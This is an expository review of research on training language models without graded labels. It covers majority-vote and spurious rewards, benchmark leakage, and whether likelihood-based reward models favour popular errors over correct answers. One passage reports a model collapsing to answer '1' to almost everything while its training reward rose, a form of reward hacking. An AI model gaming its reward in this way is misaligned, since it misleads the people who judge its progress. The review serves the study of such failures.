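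A question's own gradient has little effect on the model's answers to it. In a batch of 128 questions, it accounted for 0.13% of the change in Qwen3-1.7B-Base's output and 0.09% of the change in Qwen3-4B-Base's. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the figure was 0.83% in a batch of 64. In a batch of 16, the shares rose to 3.4% for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, 0.9% for Qwen3-4B-Base and 25.7% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so a wrong label could matter much more in small batches.

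In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was right on about 34% of the 256 questions. Wilson and colleagues calculated that, for 76 questions where the majority was wrong, a small step along the vote-based update would still raise the expected gold reward on 82% of them. They also measured how well this update agreed with each question's own gold gradient. Most of the agreement came from the other questions, which contributed 0.075, while the question's own wrong label contributed 0.007. With gold labels, the other questions would have contributed almost the same amount, 0.074.

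The wrong label's contribution was slightly positive, perhaps because both rewards penalise responses with no readable answer. About a third of the model's responses lacked one at that point. The 76 questions also exclude those on which all 16 responses were wrong, because these have no gold gradient, so the 82% doesn't cover the questions the model did worst on.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

An update based on votes can differ from the gold update in both length and direction. Wilson and colleagues write it as

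G_mv = (1 − β) G_gold + E⊥.

The vote-based update, G_mv, is the sum of the weighted gradients when votes supply the rewards. The gold update, G_gold, is the sum for the same responses when gold labels supply the rewards. The shrinkage, β, is the part of the gold update that is missing from the vote-based update. E⊥ is the part of the vote-based update that is perpendicular to the gold update. The misdirection, R⊥, is the length of E⊥ divided by the length of the gold update.

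Suppose gold labels would move a model 100 metres north, and votes move it 98 metres north and 24 metres east. The shrinkage is 0.02 and the misdirection is 0.24, which are close to the values for Qwen3-4B-Base after 20 steps. Shrinkage works much like a lower learning rate, so further steps can make up for it. Misdirection changes where the model is heading, and its size is given by

R⊥² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g].

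Here B is the number of questions in the batch, and ε is the share of them with a false majority. The typical length is s_g for one question's gold gradient and s_e for the sideways error from one false majority. The average alignment between different questions is ρ_g for their gold gradients and ρ_e for their sideways errors, where 0 means the directions are unrelated and 1 means they are identical.

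For example, suppose 30% of questions have a false majority, s_e equals s_g, and ρ_g is 0.02.

| Questions in the batch | Misdirection if errors are unrelated (ρ_e = 0) | Misdirection if errors are aligned (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

Unrelated errors partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of the number of questions. The component that the gold gradients share grows in proportion to the number of questions, as does any component that the errors share. If the errors are aligned, the misdirection in this example is at least 0.30 at any batch size.

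The error rate matters less than one might expect. With 4,096 questions, unrelated errors on 90% of them give a misdirection of about 0.10, the same as related errors on only 5% when ρ_e is 0.08. However, the formula doesn't include shrinkage, which could remove most of the update if 90% of the labels were wrong.

### How the two updates compare

Wilson and colleagues tested three Qwen models and two Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote 16 responses to each of at least 256 mathematics problems. The researchers stored a compressed gradient for every response, so they could calculate the update under any reward from the same responses.

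They compared the directions of updates by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Even two gold updates from different questions had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84, because much of each gradient is specific to its question. To correct for this, the researchers split the questions into two halves and calculated

c = X / √(YZ).

For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the cosine between the vote-based update on one half and the gold update on the other (X) was 0.360. The cosine between the gold updates on the two halves (Y) was 0.371, and the cosine between the vote-based updates (Z) was 0.352. These values give a c of about 1.00, so the low value of X came almost entirely from the choice of questions.

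The corrected cosine was between 1.00 and 1.01 for all five models. Sampling error can push the estimate above 1. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the 95% interval was 0.988 to 1.006, which is strong evidence of agreement. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it was 0.92 to 1.07, so a real difference is still possible.

The errors from false majorities were also nearly unrelated to one another. In Qwen3-4B-Base before training, their average alignment was between 0.0002 and 0.0004, about the same as for gradients under a random reward. Gold gradients had an average alignment of 0.022 on questions with a correct majority and 0.007 on questions with a false majority.

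These comparisons leave out questions on which every response earned the same gold reward. If all 16 responses are wrong, the model learns nothing from gold labels, but majority voting still rewards the most common wrong answer. When the researchers included all 256 questions for Qwen3-4B-Base, the expected direction hardly changed (the corrected cosine was still 0.985), but individual updates strayed much further from it, with misdirection rising from 0.43 to 0.75.

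### When errors point the same way

To separate the rate of errors from their structure, Wilson and colleagues applied other rewards to the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Reward | Responses with a wrong reward | Corrected cosine with gold |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels with random flips | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Gold labels with random flips | 30.8% | 1.04 |
| Gold labels with flips based on length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
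| Gold labels with flips based on length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Random vote | 18.9% | 0.96 |
| Learned reward model | Not applicable | 0.98 |

Random flips only shrink the expected update. If a gold reward r is flipped with probability ε, its expected value is (1 − 2ε)r + ε. The added ε is the same for every response, so it disappears when training subtracts the average. With 30% flips, the expected update keeps its direction and 40% of its size.

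The length-based flips marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. They pushed the model towards shorter responses on every question, so the errors added up. With about 31% of rewards wrong, the update pointed slightly away from the gold direction.

Of these rewards, the random vote comes closest to rewarding popularity directly. It picks one response at random and rewards every response with the same answer, so an answer's chance of being rewarded equals its frequency. This favours common answers on every question, whereas a majority vote differs from gold only where the majority is wrong. The random vote's expected update has a corrected cosine of 0.96 with the gold update, which is an angle of about 16 degrees. For the ready-made learned reward model, the angle was about 11 degrees. Both differences are small but statistically clear, and larger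 batches would not remove them.

The damage depends on the size of the errors and their direction relative to the gold update, as well as on how closely the errors align with one another. At a 20% error rate, the reward model's errors were slightly more aligned with one another than the length rule's (0.054 against 0.043), yet the reward model's update stayed far closer to gold.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and also concluded that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. In experiments by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without reversals. When Egashira and colleagues used a reward that wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python", accuracy on arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%.

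The review also includes evidence that the share of wrong labels still matters. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 30% of questions. Zhu used a model's own wrong answers as the wrong labels, which resemble false majorities more than random flips do. Final accuracy fell steadily as the share of these labels rose, and was 9 points lower on MATH-500 when every label was wrong.

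Popularity bias is most dangerous when a misconception affects many questions. A model that expands (a + b)² as a² + b², for example, will make related mistakes throughout algebra, and votes will reward the same false step each time. Wilson and colleagues likewise expect votes to fail where misconceptions are widely shared.

The average alignment measure could miss a misconception confined to one topic. If 5% of false majorities come from one misconception and have an alignment of 0.1 with each other, and all other errors are unrelated, the average over all pairs is 0.05² × 0.1 = 0.00025, which is within the range measured for Qwen3-4B-Base. The overall update would hardly change direction, but the model could still get worse at that topic.

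This reasoning doesn't apply to the tutoring systems that store a separate value for each program. Those systems don't adjust one set of shared parameters, so correct counts at other programs can't outweigh a popular mistake at one program. When a language model's majority vote on a question is wrong, the wrong label does little harm to training, but anyone who relies on that vote for an answer still gets the wrong one.

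### Over a whole training run

Agreement at each step doesn't guarantee that two training runs reach the same result. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with votes and once with gold labels, on the same questions in the same order. After 20 steps, single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 points with gold labels. Majority-vote accuracy over 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes, but to 84.5% with gold labels.

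Training on votes recovered about 90% of the gain by the first measure, but only about a quarter by the second. It mostly taught the model to give its usual best answer more reliably, and corrected far fewer false majorities than training on gold labels did.

Larger batches don't seem to close the gap with gold training. With 512 questions per step instead of 256, gold training was still ahead at step 10, though the difference was within the margin of error. One possible cause is that errors accumulate across steps. Errors at different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for gold gradients and 0.001 for random rewards. Over the nine steps measured, the total error grew slightly faster than it would have if the errors had been unrelated.

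Labels also become less useful as the model changes. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the model's responses using the original model's majority answers. These old labels were almost as accurate as new ones (33% correct against 35%), but they delivered 63% of the gold update, while new labels delivered 98%. Updating the labels may therefore speed up learning, but it may also make collapse possible, since fixed labels prevented collapse in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment.

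The published results cover too short a period to test for collapse. Both runs lasted 26 steps, or 6,656 questions, but Wilson and colleagues report test scores only up to step 20, after 5,120 questions. In Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run, accuracy began to fall only after at least 6,400 questions. Qwen3-1.7B-Base had a corrected cosine of 0.998 before training, but in *Don't Peek at the Answer* the same model came to answer "1" to almost everything. Its average training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 as its accuracy fell. The collapse fits the theory, because answering "1" is an error shared by nearly every question, but the high cosine before training did not predict it.

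### Prior ability and leaked questions

Some of the gain from training on majority votes may have little to do with the labels. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, and gained 29.1 points with gold labels, 27.1 with majority votes and 21.4 with random rewards. When they trained it only on questions where its majority answer was wrong, and rewarded that wrong answer, it gained 24.1 points.

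In that last case, there were no correctly labelled questions to outweigh the wrong labels. Shao and colleagues suggest that many wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reward still favoured mostly sound reasoning. A response also needs a readable final answer to match a label, and rewarding any response that put an answer in the required box, right or wrong, raised the score by 13.8 points.

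Random rewards need a different explanation, since they favour no answer over any other. Shao and colleagues first proposed clipping as a hypothesis, and their revised paper (2026) presents it as the explanation. Clipping limits how far an update can move a token's probability, often to between 80% and 120% of its previous value. For a token with a probability of 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, which it can never reach, so clipping can restrain only decreases. As a result, random rewards tend to make likely tokens even likelier.

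The training algorithm can strengthen common behaviour even when the reward doesn't depend on it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python code in its reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. Its accuracy was 60.9% when it did so and 28.0% when it didn't. Random rewards raised the share of responses with code from 65% to over 90%, but without clipping, random rewards produced no consistent improvement. Strengthening a common behaviour helps only if the behaviour is associated with higher accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92.2% of its responses and was less accurate when it did.

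Random and incorrect rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo models. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the difference from Qwen models to leaked test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, both rates were zero. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that such rewards lead Qwen models to recall memorised answers.

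Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic problems, which it couldn't have memorised. Correct rewards improved it steadily, but random rewards and rewards for matching an incorrect majority answer gave no reliable gain. This is good evidence that leakage helped the spurious rewards on MATH-500. The experiment didn't test ordinary majority voting, which can also select correct answers, so it doesn't show that such voting fails on new questions.

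Results on AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data were collected, are mixed. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, gold labels had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. But in Wang and colleagues' experiments, TTRL nearly tripled Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score. Given the first 60% of each question, the related model Qwen2.5-7B could not complete any of them, so leakage is unlikely to explain that gain. The test has only 30 questions, so neither result is very precise.

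Random rewards may also bring out abilities that have nothing to do with memorised questions. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. There was no real question to remember, so the instruction must have made the difference.

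Leakage can't easily explain Wilson and colleagues' gradient measurements. The gradients from majority votes agreed with those from gold labels on Llama models too, and a random reward showed no such agreement on the same responses. Clipping can't explain the measurements either, because the researchers took them before clipping could take effect.

Their training results are more open to these explanations. They come from a single Qwen3 model, trained with clipping and tested on MATH-500, and Wu and colleagues found signs of memorisation in Qwen3 similar to those in Qwen2.5. *Spurious Rewards* recommends comparing any new reward with random or incorrect ones, but Wilson and colleagues trained only with votes and gold labels. A run with random rewards would show how much of the 23.7-point gain depended on the votes.

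## Do reward models trained on ungraded transcripts prefer common answers to correct ones?

A majority vote counts answers a model has just written, but a reward can also come from existing unlabelled records, such as web pages, chat logs and videos. Whether such a reward favours common answers depends on how developers compute it. A reward equal to the probability of a text favours them by design. A reward that compares a text with a reference, or with other labels, favours a common error only if the reference contains the error or the model has learned it well enough.

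To illustrate several methods, suppose 1,000 people have written down how much of their brain humans use. 700 say 10% (a popular myth), 50 say nearly all of it (the correct answer), and 250 say something else.

### The probability of a text

A language model that had learned these answers perfectly would give the myth a probability of 70% and the truth 5%. If we set the multiplier α to 1 and leave out the prompt term, Li and colleagues' log-probability reward is −0.36 for the myth and −3.00 for the truth.

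Reward models usually turn a difference in scores into a preference through the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability of preferring text A to text B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

When the scores are log probabilities and α is 1, this simplifies to p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). The myth therefore wins with probability 700/750, or 93%, which is its share of the two answers. If α is 2, it wins with probability 99.5%.

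Li and colleagues don't choose this reward arbitrarily. Before a language model picks a token, it gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Li and colleagues prove that the logits can be read as the total future reward of choosing each token, if the writers of the training text were pursuing some reward and choosing in the noisy way that inverse reinforcement learning assumes. The reward of a single token a in state s is then

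r(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′),

where π is the model's probability, V is the value of a state and s′ is the state after the token. Over a whole response, the values cancel except for the one that belongs to the prompt. *LC-ERD* (2026) repeats this derivation and describes the recovered reward as capturing the logical consistency of the data. Seven hundred people who repeat the same myth are perfectly consistent.

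The proof's guarantee is weakest for rare statements. It limits the distance between the recovered reward's preferences and those of the expert who wrote the training text to at most αHε/2, where H is the number of tokens and ε is the model's largest error in any log probability. Suppose the expert uses a token once in 1,000 times and the model gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000. Then ε is at least 2.3, which puts the limit above 1 even for a one-token answer. The distance can never exceed 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out in that case.

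The reward did well on average. Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without further training to choose the better of two responses in RM-Bench, a public test of reward models. It was right 70.2% of the time, about the same as the best of four reward models trained on graded pairs (70.1%). It did best on safety (91.2%) and chat (84.7%), where there is often no single correct answer. It scored 56.7% on mathematics and 53.2% on code, where guessing would score 50%. The graded reward models were not much better in those two subjects, scoring between 51% and 62%, so the weakness isn't specific to rewards derived from probability.

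Li and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own reward, and its average score on five mathematics tests rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. We can infer little about the reward from this increase, because the model gained only 4.4 points on MATH-500. It gained far more from random rewards in Shao and colleagues' experiments, although it started from a lower score there.

### When the likeliest behaviour is to stand still

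Video shows more clearly what such a reward favours. In *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict the next frame of expert videos. They then rewarded a learner at each step with the log probability the model assigned to the frame that the learner's action produced. The method, VIPER, worked on 28 tasks, including simulated robots and Atari games.

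They warn that the most probable sequence may look nothing like the data. Their example is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In 1,000 flips we would expect about 600 heads, but the single most probable sequence is 1,000 heads. Its log probability is −511, compared with −673 for any particular sequence of 600 heads and 400 tails. A learner that maximised this reward would produce heads every time.

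Similarly, the robot arm in the demonstrations accelerated so slowly that consecutive frames were almost identical, and the video model gave high probabilities to an arm that didn't move. Learners trained on that reward rarely touched anything. Escontrela and colleagues largely solved the problem by using only every fourth frame, which made the movement visible.

They also added an exploration reward, which increases with the variety of the learner's behaviour. A learner needs this second term to match the full range of behaviour in the videos rather than only the most likely behaviour. Without it, the learner's behaviour collapsed.

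This is direct evidence that a likelihood reward can favour common behaviour over useful behaviour, but not direct evidence about common errors, because the experts' slow movement wasn't a mistake. The videos also contained few mistakes to copy. For the Atari games and most of the simulated robots, Escontrela and colleagues first trained agents on the true reward and then kept the best 50 or 100 of every 1,000 attempts. They had therefore used labels to select the unlabelled videos, much as Piech and colleagues did when they counted only students who solved the puzzle. Escontrela and colleagues acknowledge that expert data of this kind is hard to get in the real world, and that noisy demonstrations could lead the learner to worse behaviour.

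### Telling the records from the learner's own work

In adversarial imitation, a classifier learns to distinguish recorded behaviour from the learner's. The learner earns a high reward when the classifier takes its behaviour for a recording. If the classifier is ideal and sees equal numbers of both, its log odds for a text y are

r(y) = log [p_records(y) / p_learner(y)].

Even uncommon text can earn a high reward if it appears more often in the transcripts than in the learner's output. For example, a learner that already knows more about the brain than the people in the transcripts will probably repeat their misconceptions less often than they do, so the reward model can favour those misconceptions over correct answers.

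| Answer | Share in the records | Share in the learner's output | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 40% | +0.56 |
| Nearly all of it | 5% | 35% | −1.95 |
| Something else | 25% | 25% | 0 |

The classifier penalises the correct answer because the learner gives it more often than the writers in the records do. Training continues until the learner answers "10%" 70% of the time, the same rate as in the records, at which point every reward is 0. A learner that maximised the probability of its answers would give the 10% myth every time.

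Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) applies the same contrast to language models. It trains a model to prefer the recorded response over one the model wrote itself, and stops having an effect when the two look alike.

The simplest remedy is to use better records, such as records of successful behaviour. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a method called DIRECT that compares a learner's behaviour with past successes. This requires each outcome to be labelled, but it would remove any popular error that leads to failure.

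Escontrela and colleagues note that classifiers often tell the two sources apart by irrelevant differences, another weakness but one unrelated to popularity. In their experiments, an adversarial method did much worse with expert videos of many tasks than with expert videos of only the current task, possibly because the classifier learned to rate every frame from the current task as fake.

### Recognising who wrote a text

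Dou and colleagues' own method, POLAR, trains a reward model to recognise whether the same language model wrote two texts. For each prompt, the training data contain two responses from one model, A₁ and A₂, and one from another model, B. The loss is

−log σ(r(A₁, A₂) − r(A₁, B)),

where σ is the function that the Bradley–Terry formula uses to turn a difference into a probability. The loss falls as the pair from the same model scores further above the mixed pair. Nobody has to judge which response is better, so developers can generate as much of this data as they can afford.

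After this stage, the reward model can compare any response with a reference, and the choice of reference largely determines what it rewards. Suppose 90% of the models in the pool usually repeat the brain myth and 10% usually give the truth, and each model gives its usual answer 80% of the time. An ideal discriminator would score the myth 0.24 higher than the truth if the reference contains the myth, and the truth 0.58 higher than the myth if the reference contains the truth. Agreement on a rare answer counts for more because it is better evidence that the same model wrote both texts. This weighting is close to the opposite of popularity bias, but it helps only if the reference is correct. Dou and colleagues suggest that people or strong language models could write the references, but a strong language model may repeat a misconception that other models share.

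The published results don't isolate the effect of the ungraded stage, because Dou and colleagues trained POLAR further on human-ranked responses before using it. In their main test, they gave the reward model the best of several ranked responses as a reference and checked whether it scored the second best above the third. On science and technology questions it did so 81.0% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the best competitor.

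Using POLAR to train the language model InternLM3-8B-Instruct raised its average score on 20 tests from 56.5% to 63.2%. The average was 60.8% without the ungraded stage, and 59.7% without the references as well. The ungraded stage therefore added about 2.4 points, but these averages don't show how it affected questions that most models get wrong.

*GRAM* (2025), which describes a reward model that learns from both labelled and unlabelled data, leaves the same gap. The model, built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, beat two ordinary types of reward model by 11.0 and 5.1 points in average accuracy on RewardBench, another public test. However, it could give popular errors more reward on a small share of questions without changing that average much.

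### Labels that fit together

A language model can also label the data itself. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for the set of labels that makes most sense as a whole. They score a labelled set D as

U(D) = α P(D) − I(D).

P(D) is the sum of the log probabilities that the model assigns to each label given all the others. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one question that are both labelled true. The search starts with a few random labels, often eight. It then adds or changes one label at a time, usually keeping a change that raises the score and sometimes accepting one that lowers it.

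This formula has no term for popularity, but it could still favour common answers because "what most people say" may be as coherent a concept as "what is true". Suppose a set has 100 claims, and the model can predict each label from the others with a probability of 0.90 when the labels follow the truth and 0.80 when they follow common belief. P(D) is then about −10.5 for truth and −22.3 for common belief, so the true labels score higher. If the probability for common belief is 0.95 instead, its P(D) rises to about −5.1, and the common-belief labels score higher.

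*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from theory, proving that methods of this kind succeed when the pretrained model approximates the process that produced the data well. A model that has learned a misconception better than the fact does not meet that condition on the questions the misconception affects.

Wen and colleagues tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. When Lin and colleagues introduced it in 2021, the largest language models they tried were generally the least truthful. We would expect this if models that imitate human writing better also imitate its errors better.

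In newer results, by contrast, the larger model did better. Wen and colleagues gave Llama 3 models the proposed answers and had them label each one true or false. The 70-billion-parameter model was about as accurate with labels it had found for itself as with gold labels, while the 8-billion-parameter model was moderately less accurate with its own labels. Both the earlier and newer results can be right, because judging an answer is a different task from writing one. A model may repeat a myth when continuing a text but still label it false when given the alternatives side by side.

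This is the best evidence here against the worry, because the test consists of popular errors and the method used no labels. One obvious weakness is that TruthfulQA had been public for about three years when Llama 3 appeared, so the model may have seen its questions and answers. Wen and colleagues were suspicious of their own results, so they deleted the labels from their files and repeated the experiment. This rules out the possibility that their code accidentally used the labels, but not that the model saw them during pretraining.

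They also built a task on which the method was certain to fail. They pretended to prefer poems that mention the sun and asked a model which of two poems was better. Its labels agreed with their preference no more often than chance. A perfectly consistent set of labels existed, but the model had no reason to connect the sun with quality. The method finds the concept most salient to the model, so it can be relied on to favour a correct but uncommon answer only if the model has learned to distinguish truth from common belief in that subject.

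Wen and colleagues then used a pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of responses and trained a reward model on those labels. An assistant trained with this reward model scored about as well on average as one trained with production-grade human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety but lower scores on mathematics and code. The scores came from another reward model, so they may partly measure what the two reward models have in common.

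### What the user writes next

Chat logs contain a further signal, because the user's next message often shows how they reacted to the answer. They may say thanks, object, or ask the same question again. A classifier can turn that reply into a reward for the previous answer.

Such a reward measures whether users accepted an answer, and people more readily accept what they already believe. Suppose 80 of 100 users believe the brain myth. They accept an answer that repeats it 90% of the time and one that contradicts it 40% of the time. The other 20 know the truth, and accept the myth 20% of the time and the truth 90% of the time. Overall, users accept the myth 76% of the time and the truth 50% of the time.

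A user's reply is more reliable evidence of whether an answer is correct when it depends on something other than the user's beliefs. If a user runs the suggested code and replies with an error message, the code has failed, however popular it is. A sensible use of chat logs would therefore give more weight to replies that report a result than to replies that only say thanks.

### What reward models keep from pretraining

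Most reward models start as language models trained on vast amounts of ungraded text, and developers then train them on graded pairs. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated how much the ungraded text still influences reward models after this second stage. They had ten leading reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma open models, score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to 54 questions, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

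Christian and colleagues compared the scores using two word lists from psychology, one for agency (such as "success" and "skills") and one for communion (such as "love" and "friends"). On questions about the best thing, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those built on Gemma did. The pattern reversed on questions about the worst thing. The effect was medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), meaning that the averages differed by a little under half a standard deviation.

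The underlying language models, including versions that had received only pretraining, already showed the same pattern in the probabilities they assigned to these words. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma model on the same graded pairs. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over the first few thousand steps, and stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training.

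Training on more graded pairs reduced the difference between the reward models built on Llama and Gemma, which became small at roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Both still differed from a reward model built on Qwen, even after 100,000 pairs. Two published reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, although their training method is designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities and may have preserved its preferences too.

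These experiments show that what a model learns from ungraded text can affect its rewards even after a lot of grading. They are indirect evidence about popular errors, because the question of what the greatest thing is has no correct answer. Also, nobody measured how often "love" and "freedom" appear in the two families' training data.

Reward models trained on graded data can also exaggerate a mild majority preference in that data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of responses from the training data of four reward models. When only one response in a pair used a list or similar structure, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues then produced pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature and compared the models' choices with those of human judges. When that feature was structure, the models preferred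 the structured version 89.5% of the time.

People also liked structure in those pairs, so they and the reward models mostly agreed. Jargon is a better example of a rule that the reward models took too far. In training pairs where only one response had jargon, people had chosen that response 54.4% of the time. On the new pairs, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges more than half the time. Across all five features in the study (structure, jargon, length, flattery and vagueness), the average correlation was −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the choices of a strong reward model.

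Human raters also show the typicality bias that *Verbalized Sampling* measured, so adding grades doesn't necessarily remove a preference for common answers. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) finds that reward models judge mathematical reasoning largely by its structure and learned patterns, without verifying that each step leads to the next. They could therefore give a familiar wrong solution a high score. But the learned reward model that Wilson and colleagues tested pushed a language model in almost the same direction as gold labels did, so these faults don't necessarily dominate training.

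### How a rare truth can score highly

The brain example treats all 1,000 writers alike. Real text contains clues about who is writing, and a language model predicts different answers from different writers. Suppose 90% of the texts on a question come from casual writers, who repeat a myth 90% of the time and give the truth 2% of the time. The other 10% come from specialists, who repeat the myth 10% of the time and give the truth 80% of the time.

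| What the prompt suggests | Probability of the myth | Probability of the truth | Truth's reward minus the myth's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the writer | 82% | 10% | −2.1 |
| A specialist is writing (90% likely) | 18% | 72% | +1.4 |

The training data are the same in both rows, and the correct answer is rare in them. A few words of context are enough to reverse the ranking if the model has learned to associate specialists with that answer.

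Li and colleagues show that instructions can change such rewards greatly. Among responses written to suit different fields, the reward picked the one intended for academics 76.9% of the time when instructed to judge as an academic would, but only 30.4% of the time when given an instruction suited to entertainment. This shows that context can reverse a ranking, but the change is in taste more than in accuracy, so it doesn't show that context makes the reward more accurate.

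A more direct approach is to ask the model whether an answer is correct and use the probability of "Yes" as the reward. Li and colleagues point out that this is a special case of their formula, in which the prompt contains the question, the answer and a request for a verdict. The reward then depends on how often people call such an answer correct, which can be quite different from how often they give it. This approach was not reliably better in the RM-Bench comparison. It scored slightly higher than the plain probability on mathematics (58.5% against 56.7%) and clearly higher on the pairs classed as hard (57.8% against 49.4%), but it scored much lower on code and had a lower overall average (64.6% against 70.2%).

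If one model has learned from better sources than another, developers can also use the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities to the other model's as the reward. Christian and colleagues use this log ratio to describe how two models differ. Suppose a general model gives the brain myth 70% and the truth 5%, and a version with extra training on textbooks gives them 50% and 30%. The textbook version still gives the myth a higher probability than the truth, so a reward based on its probabilities alone would favour the myth. The log ratio is log(50/70), or −0.34, for the myth and log(30/5), or +1.79, for the truth.

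Ratios are unreliable for very improbable texts. A nonsense word whose probability rises from one in 100 million to one in a million scores 4.61, far more than the truth. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. The truth then scores 0.31, the myth −0.20 and the nonsense word almost exactly 0. This weighting makes the reward depend on frequency again, so a truth that is very improbable under both models would also score close to 0.

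All these remedies need an outside judgement that specialists are the people to imitate, say, or that textbooks are better than most text. Armstrong and Mindermann say a learner needs normative assumptions of this kind. Making the judgement takes far less work than grading individual answers, but it fails when the specialists share the misconception.

### An experiment that would measure the effect

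None of these studies varies how common an error is in ungraded training text and then measures the resulting reward. The closest is a side experiment in which Christian and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to use ten words about authority more often. Their weighted log ratio recovered those words better than the other formulas they tested for comparing the trained model with the original. The experiment used only one level of training, and the words were neither right nor wrong.

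Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, trained reward models on preference labels they had deliberately biased by gender, and the standard models largely reproduced the bias. The same approach would work with ungraded text if researchers planted errors in the text instead of biasing labels.

Researchers would have to invent the facts, as in Abreu and colleagues' simulations, so that no model could know them in advance. For each fact, they would write two answers of the same length and toss a coin to decide which counted as right. They would then create collections with the same number of documents, varying the share that gave the wrong answer from 10% to 90%. Finally, they would train identical models on these collections and calculate the reward of both answers with each of the methods above.

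The results would fit a simple equation if frequency acted in the way the likelihood formula implies:

r(wrong) − r(right) = a + b log(n_wrong / n_right),

where n_wrong and n_right are the numbers of documents that give each answer. The slope b measures how strongly the reward follows popularity. It is 1 for a perfectly trained model whose reward is its log probability, and 0 if popularity has no effect. The constant a is the advantage of the wrong answer when both are equally common, so a negative value means that something other than frequency favours the truth. If a were −1 and b were 0.5, for example, the wrong answer would need to be about 7.4 times as common as the right one before it earned more.

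The documents must also contain some clue to the truth, or no method could do better than counting. Some writers could be right about nearly everything else they mention, and some facts could follow from others, as a person's age follows from their date of birth. Removing these clues from half of the collections would show whether the models had used them. Researchers could also vary how many writers repeat an error while keeping the number of documents fixed, to test whether the reward treats an error repeated by one prolific writer the same way as one shared by many.

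Finally, researchers would need to train a model on each reward and count that model's wrong answers, because a reward model can do well on comparisons and still train other models poorly. Dou and colleagues found that two versions of POLAR had similar accuracy on ranked responses but produced clearly different results when used to train other models. Repeating the experiment with larger models would test whether the improvement with size that Wen and colleagues saw on TruthfulQA also occurs with facts that no model could have seen before.

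## Does the bias grow when outputs become the next round's data?

A biased estimate can stay wrong by the same amount for years. If tutoring software counts the hundred programming students once and never updates its records, the wrong edit leads the right one by 60 to 20 for every later class. A feedback loop begins when hints change what students do and the software adds their moves to its records. Suppose 40 of the next hundred students follow the hint regardless of what they would have done alone, and the other 60 behave like the first class. The wrong edit then gets 76 moves from the second class and the right one gets 12, so the ratio rises from 3 to 1 in the first class to more than 6 to 1 in the second.

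In the class after that, the lead stays where it is, because new students arrive with the same habits and the same share of them follow the hint. A language model retrained on its own output gets no such fresh start. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, give a formula that covers both cases. For a single answer, it is

p′ = (1 − m) p_ref + m p H,

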